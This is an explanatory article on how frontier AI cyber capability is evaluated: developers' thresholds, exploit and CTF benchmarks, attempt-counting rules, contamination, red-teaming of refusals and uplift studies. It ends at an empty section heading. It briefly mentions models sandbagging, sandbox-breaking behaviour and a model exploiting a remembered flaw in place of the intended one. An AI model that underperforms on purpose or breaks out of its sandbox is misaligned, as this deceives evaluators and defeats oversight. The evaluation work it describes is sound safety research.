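# Evaluating the cyber capability of frontier AI: benchmarks, expert exercises, red-teaming and human uplift studies

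## What does an evaluation of AI cyber capability have to establish?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, damage or take over computer systems without their owner's permission. Serious attacks have traditionally needed skilled people, time and money. General-purpose AI models can now write software, run programs and work through long technical tasks with little help. These abilities are useful to both defenders and attackers, since a weakness that a model finds in a program can be repaired by the program's maker or used by an intruder. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore test what their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could contribute to an attack. Governments also test these models, and in the UK the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this.

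At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers signed voluntary commitments to identify and manage intolerable risks from their models and to publish how they would do so. Their published frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger protections. An evaluation has to establish whether a model has reached such a level. This is difficult because the thresholds describe harm in the world, while most tests take place in closed environments.

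### The steps of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, from gathering information to reaching the objective. Lockheed Martin's well-known version has seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts this version for testing models.

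An everyday example shows how the stages of a cyberattack fit together. Suppose an employee wants to surprise a colleague with a birthday cake in the colleague's locked office. She finds out which office it is and when the colleague goes to lunch (reconnaissance). She bakes the cake and hides it in a printer-paper box (weaponization, the preparation of whatever the attack will carry). She brings the box to the corridor (delivery) and gets into the office because the door's latch is faulty (exploitation). She leaves a friend inside with the cake (installation) and texts him when the colleague is on her way back (command and control), and he lights the candles (actions on objectives). The surprise fails if any step fails, so skill at baking is weak evidence that the whole plan will work.

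Exploitation requires two skills that evaluators try to distinguish. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development is working out how to use that weakness to gain unauthorized access reliably. Someone could find many vulnerabilities without ever exploiting one. Many faults only make a program crash, and getting from a crash to control of the machine takes a good deal of work. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched.

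Readers can easily mistake a test of exploit development for a test of vulnerability discovery, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, reports results on ExploitBench, which gives the model known vulnerabilities and tests only whether it can develop exploits for them. OpenAI then built a newer set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. While working on that set, the model discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits, so a test designed to measure exploit development also produced evidence about discovery.

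### Two questions behind the thresholds

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest Western developers, compares four kinds of threshold developers could use. A threshold on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. A threshold on risk itself, expressed as the probability and size of a harm, is the most direct but the hardest to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model helps to bring about a specified harmful scenario. A capability threshold is based on whether the model has a specified ability. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds for cybersecurity as a workable compromise.

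Whatever their form, the thresholds mostly concern two questions: whether the model lets people with little skill mount serious attacks (uplift), and whether it can carry out an attack from beginning to end without a person (autonomy). Uplift could increase the number of capable attackers. A human operator tires and can attend to only so many targets, so an autonomous model could attack many more at once.

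The February 2026 report lists the members' wording side by side. Amazon's threshold concerns uplift. It is met if a model would enable a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Microsoft's "High" level applies when a model gives a low-to-medium skilled actor meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. One of Meta's thresholds concerns autonomy, specifically the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Anthropic's entry covered both uplift and autonomy, referring to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks.

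OpenAI has two levels, and they recur throughout the literature on this subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" as the removal of existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can meet it by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (moderately well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model at this level needs safeguards before release. "Critical" also has two alternative conditions:

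- The model can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

A model rated "Critical" requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what those safeguards must be. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached this level.

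Both of OpenAI's definitions concern automation and don't mention novices, who would benefit only as a consequence. The Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on the two questions, which is a fair summary of the field, but an evaluation that shows a model has reached one company's threshold may not settle whether it has reached another's. The Forum acknowledges that the adjectives in these thresholds leave much to judgement. Nobody has fixed what counts as "significant" or "material" uplift, or which protections make a target "hardened". Most frameworks also barely cover highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. Microsoft's "Critical" level is an exception, since one of its conditions concerns help to experts.

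Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. Amazon counts only what a model adds beyond publicly available research and tools. OpenAI tracks a risk only if nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools from around 2021. The gap between these baselines grows as capable models become public, so a model may add a great deal compared with a 2021 search engine but very little compared with last year's free model.

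The Forum's table gives the wording as of January 2026, and some of the documents behind it have since changed. Anthropic restructured its policy on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published, so the table's entry for Anthropic records the earlier policy. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April, keeps a critical level for cyber risk and adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, but not for cyber.

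OpenAI's definitions of "High" and "Critical" cyber capability have barely changed. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in California and the European Union, in addition to its existing Preparedness Framework. Cyber Tiers 2 and 3 in the new document repeat "High" and "Critical" almost word for word, though Tier 2 adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". The new document also covers smaller harms. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the new document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI (2026) stated at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said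 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Two weeks later OpenAI still assessed Astra against the old definition of "Critical". It dropped the word "tool-augmented" from the definition, but its explanation of the finding refers to a model "with the right tools and access", so the substance appears to be the same.

### The methods

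Evaluators can use several kinds of test. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy but splits one of its categories in two.

| Method | Subject | Target | Scoring | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | A model answering questions | None | Share of correct answers | Neither directly |
| Capability benchmark | A model with tools | Separate practical tasks | Automatic check of each task | Autonomy, in single steps |
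| Capture-the-flag task (CTF) | A model with tools | A self-contained security puzzle | Retrieval of a hidden string | Autonomy, in single steps |
| Cyber range | A model with tools | A simulated network of several machines | Progress along the attack chain | Autonomy, over the whole chain |
| Expert-led exercise | A model and the specialists who work with it | Systems that the specialists choose | Specialists' judgement | Mainly autonomy, on hard targets |
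| Red-teaming | A model and its safeguards | The model's own behaviour | Dangerous behaviour that testers bring out | What users can obtain |
| Safeguard evaluation | A model and its safeguards | A fixed set of harmful requests | Share of requests refused | What users can obtain |
| Human uplift trial | People with and without AI | The same task for both groups | Difference in success or speed | Uplift |

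The Frontier Model Forum groups expert-led exercises and red-teaming together as "red-team exercises" because specialists carry out both. OpenAI's work on Astra gives a good reason to separate them. In one part, experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system to learn what it could do. In another, testers looked for ways around its refusals to learn what a user could get out of it. A model might do very well in the first exercise while testers get little out of it in the second, so averaging the results would be a mistake.

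Automated tests are cheap to repeat and can compare many models over time. Exercises with people cost more, but the participants can adapt better to what they find. This difference has made the published evidence uneven. An appendix to the Forum's report lists more than forty public documents that describe or refer to cyber evaluations. Only two include an uplift study, both from Meta in 2024. Uplift studies measure uplift most directly, but developers and researchers have published least about them, at least in this list, which the Forum does not present as complete.

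### Elicitation

A language model by itself produces only text. To attack a simulated network, it needs a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output so the model can continue. The model also needs instructions, security tools, and a budget of computing power and attempts. Elicitation is the work testers do with all of these to get the model's best performance.

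A model's chance of completing a task can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose that a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 64% for twenty attempts. A benchmark that allows only one attempt would therefore understate how useful the model is to an attacker who can easily try twenty times. How many attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the attacker it is meant to represent, and in particular on whether a failed attempt alerts the defender.

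OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of a model. Under its framework, testers should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify it, testers should also train it further for the task (fine-tuning). Google also uses scaffolding and extra computing power, and warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. The Frontier Model Forum considers results difficult to compare across companies because developers have no common standard for these methods.

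OpenAI treats every elicitation result as a lower bound. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails could still succeed with a different set-up, such as a better scaffold that appears a month after release. The model might also perform below its real ability, which is known as sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's framework prescribes either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate.

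This is slightly at odds with another principle in OpenAI's governance document, which says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. The reasoning works when the test is much easier than the threshold, since a model that cannot solve simple puzzles is very unlikely to take over a well-protected network. But the strength of a failed test as evidence depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and the gap between those abilities and the threshold shrinks as models improve. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility.

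A test result depends on the model's safeguards as well as its tools and budget. The Frontier Model Forum describes three points at which developers test: before any safety measures, to find the model's maximum ability; after adding safeguards, to see how much they reduce it; and as close to release as possible, because late training can change a model. A score from the first point does not show what an ordinary customer will be able to do with the model. OpenAI notes beside its Astra results that they reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, and not the default configuration. Without that note, a reader might credit the public product with abilities that its filters block. A reader who saw only a test of the public product might wrongly conclude that the underlying model lacked those abilities.

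### Testing the steps that cost attackers most

No evaluator can test every step of every kind of attack. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for concentrating on the steps that take attackers the most time and expertise. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, and such steps have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. In their view, the main danger of frontier AI is that it could make these steps much quicker and easier. In the story of the cake, plenty of employees can bake one in an afternoon, but hardly anyone knows about the faulty latch. A machine that lists every faulty latch in the building would therefore affect the office's security far more than one that bakes twice as fast.

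Their procedure borrows from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues propose a basket of typical attacks, to see where AI changes the price. The work has four stages:

1. They assembled the basket from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past incidents, and arrived at seven representative types of attack, phishing and malware among them.
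2. They looked for the bottlenecks in each type, using data on real breaches and experts' estimates of what the steps cost relative to one another.
3. For each bottleneck, testers measure how far the model lowers the cost: how long it takes compared with a person or with other tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise it still demands from its user, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.
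4. They combine these measurements into a score for how much the model could change the economics of attacking.

The scheme is attractive because defenders can act on its results. Evidence that one step of a common attack has become cheap to carry out shows a hospital where to spend its money, whereas a high score on a puzzle about taking software apart does not. The researchers also found that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection, and persistence (keeping access once inside).

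The scheme is harder to put into practice, because estimates of cost are subjective and depend on context, as Rodriguez and colleagues concede. The headline result from their own benchmark of 50 unpublished CTFs was the number of tasks solved, 11 of 50 for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. That result is now out of date, and a count of solved tasks does not show what an attack would cost. A basket of past attacks can also become unrepresentative, as a price index does when one good becomes cheap and people buy more of it. Attackers will similarly shift to the attacks that AI makes cheaper, and the basket will be slow to register a kind of attack that only AI makes affordable. Rodriguez and colleagues expect adversaries to adapt and intend the basket to be updated, but new attacks can be added only once they are known.

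The idea has nevertheless spread. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help.

### A person with a model, and a model alone

The main obstacle to a cyberattack depends on who is attacking. Exploit development may stop a beginner but be routine for a professional team, which is limited instead by how many targets it can work on at once. For a model acting alone, the obstacle may be something neither would notice, such as keeping track of what it has already tried. Uplift and autonomy therefore need different experiments. Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who do not, so measuring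 it requires human participants. Autonomy is what the model and its tools can do without human help, so any hint from an operator spoils the measurement.

If a model can carry out a whole attack from a one-line goal, a beginner needs only to type that line, provided the safeguards let the request through. But a model that fails halfway through every simulated network may still help a beginner by explaining the one step they could never get past. Below full autonomy, strong scores do not guarantee uplift, because a beginner may not know what to ask for or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Measuring uplift at that level therefore requires observing beginners as they attempt tasks with the model.

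## What do automated benchmarks measure?

Automated benchmarks test a model working alone on a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score, so their results are more direct evidence about autonomy than about uplift.

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on what the testers tell the model at the start and what they count as success. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026. Five of these benchmarks show how much the designs differ.

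### Five benchmarks

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles from four competitions. In each puzzle, the model must retrieve a hidden string, and the usual score is the share of puzzles it solves without hints. The puzzles draw on a mixture of security skills, so the score doesn't show which skills a model lacks.

CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with real, publicly known vulnerabilities. It is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that numbers such flaws. A model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to files. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 in a configuration it calls "0-day", in which the model receives neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. The label is a little misleading because the flaws are already public, but the model does have to find the flaw before it can exploit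 it. A failure doesn't show which of these two steps went wrong.

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version, which helps confirm that the model triggered the right flaw. This tests a narrow skill, since the description removes most of the work of finding the flaw and the model never has to take control of the machine.

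The last two benchmarks focus on exploit development. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with standard protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the developers' fix, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. Testers award credit on a 16-step scale that runs from reaching the faulty code, through crashes and partial control of memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the top step receives all 16 points for that flaw.

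ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and ordinary programs. For each flaw, the model receives a description and a demonstration that triggers it. The default setting turns off the standard protections. To get any credit, the model has to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret string, and a second AI model then checks that it used the intended flaw. A model that completed half the steps on every task would score 50% under ExploitBench's rule and zero under ExploitGym's.

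| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | Success | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 CTFs | The puzzle | Hidden string | Mixed |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | In OpenAI's version, no description or source code | Any one of eight outcomes | Discovery and exploit development together |
| CyberGym | 1,507 historical flaws | A description of the flaw | A crash that the patched program survives | Reproducing a known flaw |
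| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Description, source code and fix | Up to 16 steps towards running code | Exploit development |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Description, source code and a demonstration | Running code through the intended flaw | Exploit development |

### How many attempts count

Extra attempts raise a model's chance of success, so every benchmark needs a rule for counting them. Under pass@1, the score for a task is the chance of success in a single attempt, which testers usually estimate by averaging over several attempts. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts at a task scores 20% at pass@1. The chance that twelve attempts all fail is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so the same model scores about 93% at pass@12, and readers could easily mistake the gap for a difference between two generations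 of model.

There is also no safe way to convert one figure into the other. Suppose a different model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. It also scores 20% at pass@1, but it still scores 20% at pass@12 because extra attempts don't help it. Real models fall in between. SRE-Bench, for example, contains 262 tasks in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% at pass@1, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives 99.2% at pass@4. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the pass@4 score would have been 99.98%. The difference is about two tasks, which Astra failed on all four attempts.

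Developers use many different rules to score repeated attempts. Epoch AI lists pass@1 for Cybench and CyberGym, pass@8 for an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), pass@12 for OpenAI's CTFs and pass@16 for OpenAI's simulated networks. Scores also depend on how pass@k is calculated. OpenAI ran each of its CTFs 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). Taken literally, this gives full marks to a CTF solved in only one of 16 attempts, whereas averaging over every possible group of 12 attempts would give 75%.

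The same benchmark can be scored in different ways. For ExploitBench, Epoch averages the steps a model reaches over all its attempts. OpenAI follows the benchmark's intended scoring, which pools five attempts and gives full credit for a flaw if any of them ends in code execution. A model that achieved code execution in one of five attempts on every flaw, and completed no steps in the other four, would score 100% under OpenAI's method and 20% under Epoch's.

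### Saturation and faulty tasks

Models saturated Cybench in about two years. Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for developers and governments, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By June 2026, Epoch considered both Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated by Mythos Preview. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench and its own CTFs because models had saturated them too.

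The complaint that public benchmarks are too easy is widespread in the industry. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that his firm's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 it regarded these benchmarks as "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater sells a competing kind of test, but Anthropic also found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to capture what Mythos Preview could do when it released the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards, and Anthropic worked with the researchers who built them. Epoch described both as unsaturated in June, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, so the new, harder tests may not last much longer than the old ones did.

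A benchmark can also be saturated well below 100%, because some of its tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest attainable score. It suspects the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. A model that crashes the program through a different flaw fails the task, perhaps only because it misunderstood. Anthropic reported that frontier models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

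Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialized security model, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The test has 1,507 tasks, so chance alone can move a score by nearly two percentage points either way, and the highest achievable score may be only slightly above 85%. The order of the top two therefore shows very little about which model is better.

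ExploitGym has a much lower ceiling. Its makers did not limit it to flaws that can lead to running code, and they estimated for Epoch that 60–70% of the flaws can do so in the default setting. Epoch therefore divides the raw score by 0.65. In the benchmark's first results, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks, which is 13.4% of the whole set but 20.6% of the roughly 584 tasks that Epoch treats as solvable.

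The correction doesn't account for every discrepancy. Machine Heart reports 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, nearly twice the original raw figure for a model of the same name. The most likely explanation is that the model was elicited differently, with a different scaffold or a larger computing budget. This gap between two runs of one model is as large as many that companies announce between two models.

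Grading errors can also distort scores. SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, has a public grading program. OpenAI found that the program did not reliably detect whether a model had hit the intended flaw, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI used an audit by another AI agent instead and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

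### Contamination

A benchmark's tasks, or their solutions, may appear in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid in cybersecurity because all five benchmarks in the table draw on puzzles or flaws that were already public. Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they solved competition puzzles or exploited well-known bugs, and these accounts then become training data.

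In an ExploitBench test that OpenAI describes, testers gave Astra the description of a 2023 V8 flaw and its fix. Astra failed to build a working exploit for that flaw, but it then recalled another V8 flaw, from 2024, and took control through that one. OpenAI cites this as a reason its ExploitBench results may be inflated. The attempt would have failed under ExploitGym's rule about the intended flaw.

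Memory of this kind isn't worthless to an attacker, since plenty of organizations run software that nobody has updated for years. But it is poor evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns zero-days in well-protected systems. Evaluators have tried several ways around the problem:

- OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.
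- SRE-Bench uses 19 programs that its makers wrote privately for the purpose.
- Irregular keeps its "Atomic Tasks", self-contained challenges by security experts, out of public view. On the hardest of them, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

Each remedy for contamination has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check private tasks for the sort of faults that Epoch found in CyberGym. A set of recent software flaws goes out of date as soon as developers train the next model on newer data, and if the flaws are replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Still, scores on Irregular's unpublished tasks also rose steeply, which suggests that contamination doesn't explain most of the progress since 2024.

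### The newest scores

The system card confirms that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The score pools five attempts per flaw, as the benchmark's rules require, and OpenAI ran the test with production safeguards switched off. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, which indicates that the benchmark is now far too easy for it. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber work.

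| Test | How OpenAI counts success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Steps reached, five attempts pooled | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | Rate of running code | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, updated version | Running code through the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | All six objectives met in at least one of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
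| Sandbox Bench | Hidden string retrieved | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Astra's fall from 100% on the old flaws to 39.0% on the recent ones doesn't measure how much of its score came from memory, because the recent flaws may be harder and the two figures may not count attempts in the same way. Comparing the two models on the same test is safer. As noze points out, the gap between them is proportionally wider on the recent flaws. Astra's score was 3.4 times Sol's on those, compared with about 1.3 times on the old ones, where Astra could score no higher. Contamination may have inflated both models' scores on the old test, but saturation also hid part of the difference between them.

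ExploitGym had the most room for improvement of the public exploit benchmarks, though less than Astra's score of 42.4% suggests. If roughly 65% of the updated version's 869 tasks are solvable, as in the original, Astra completed about two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) divides the cyber tests into those that inform the judgement on whether the model reaches the Critical threshold and "additional informational assessments". Such a division lets a company keep publishing a familiar score after it has stopped relying on that score.

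Anthropic's newest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber safeguards and Mythos is for approved organizations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company's CVE Rediscovery benchmark contains 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Pogorelec calls this a relative increase of 10.2%, but comparing failures can be more informative near the top of a scale. Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% of the vulnerabilities and Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4%, a reduction of about 44%.

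Anthropic reported that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal suite of cyber tests. The two companies use some of the same tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but comparing their results on these would still require the same benchmark version, the same number of attempts and a similar computing budget.

### Epoch's cyber index

An easy benchmark can't separate strong models and a hard one can't separate weak ones, so no single test can follow progress for long. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen. It adapts the method behind Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, which works rather like the marking of pupils who sat different exam papers. From an incomplete table of scores, the method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

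expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

This arrangement works well when benchmarks use different scoring rules. A benchmark scored at pass@12 is rated as easier than the same tasks scored at pass@1, provided that everyone applies the same rule to it. The arrangement works less well when a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve, is unknown. Epoch left out one new set of Anthropic results partly for this reason. For ExploitGym, however, it found that any ceiling of 50% or more led to much the same result.

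Epoch then compared the models with a straight trend line starting in early 2025. In June 2026, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even a three-month lead for Mythos Preview would be a real departure from the trend, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how large the lead was.

The index is also biased toward exploit development, which most of its benchmarks measure. Much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. An Anthropic experiment outside the index also found a large improvement in exploit development. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.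 Neither the index nor the experiment establishes a similar leap in finding flaws, and Epoch was careful not to claim one. This was one source of the dispute over how exceptional Mythos Preview was.

### AISI's time horizon

AISI measures progress in human working time. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes about 80% of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

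In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate covers the period since late 2024 and assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The revision raises the horizon's implied growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

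Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI said it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a new trend. Both models also succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the test suite, which made their limits hard to measure because the calculation relies on failures. AISI expected that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable horizon.

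The software evaluator METR had found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software engineering tasks, so the speed of progress is probably not a quirk of AISI's tasks. Extending either measure requires longer tasks and estimates of how long they take human experts. This becomes slow and expensive when the tasks take several days, which removes much of the benchmark's appeal.

### What single tasks leave out

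Despite these faults, benchmarks remain the easiest way to compare models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the Chinese model's result on ExploitBench beside those of other models, with 95% confidence intervals. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the benchmark when Kimi K3 appeared and published the result in July. An expert-led exercise could hardly have placed several models on one scale so quickly.

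Benchmarks can also record cost, which can still distinguish models after their scores have reached the ceiling. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Irregular estimated that, across its own tests, a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. For an attacker with many targets, cheaper successes may matter more than a slightly higher score.

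Benchmarks omit most of the conditions of a real attack. The testers have already chosen the target, confirmed that it is vulnerable and often described the flaw. Nobody defends the system, and clumsy attempts raise no alarm. Slater told Axios that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. This description was harsh but fair for the older CTFs. It fits less well now that some tests use current software with its normal protections.

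The skills that benchmarks test separately also have to work together. In late 2025 Irregular found that models were good at tactics, such as choosing the next command, but unreliable at strategy. They lost track of what they had learned or failed to change course at a dead end. Irregular's CyScenarioBench and AISI's simulated networks are designed to test whether models can combine these skills. A model that scores well on separate tasks may or may not do well on these tests.

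### Tests of vulnerability discovery

Vulnerability discovery is harder to benchmark than exploit development. To mark an answer automatically, testers normally need to know the flaw already, and if the flaw is public, the model may have read about it. If nobody knew of the flaw beforehand, someone has to confirm that the model's finding is genuine, and testers cannot count the flaws it missed.

In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. SEC-bench Pro looks like an exception, because OpenAI uses it to test discovery in JavaScript engines and GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored only 69.8% on it that month. By September Astra had reached 85.4%, according to noze, although OpenAI had changed the grading in the meantime. A later version adds tasks from Linux, which may make the benchmark somewhat harder again.

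Epoch named Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test as perhaps the closest test to what was missing. Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on five levels of severity, from a basic crash to complete control. The test does not need a list of known flaws, but it combines discovery with exploitation, and Anthropic keeps it private. A single combined score can hide differences between the two skills. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 identified vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at exploiting them.

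The other new tests that involve discovery have similar limits. Models already score close to the maximum on CVE Rediscovery, and the vulnerabilities it uses are public. But discovery in practice may still be improving quickly. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench leaves more room for improvement, since Astra solved 10 of its 22 challenges and Sol solved one. All but one of its vulnerabilities are zero-days, so OpenAI can't yet publish the details.

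Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses or prepared solution paths. Some require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one, so the total score does not measure discovery alone. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. As of December 2026, some tests of discovery are not yet saturated, but developers or their contractors run the clearest examples, on tasks that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

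## What do simulated networks test that single tasks leave out?

A capture-the-flag puzzle or an exploit benchmark gives a model one target and one task. An intruder in a company's network has to find the targets, decide which are worth attacking, and use what they gain from each one to reach the next. Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can do all of this. Of the automated tests, ranges come closest to requiring the autonomy that several developers' thresholds describe.

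### How testers build and score a range

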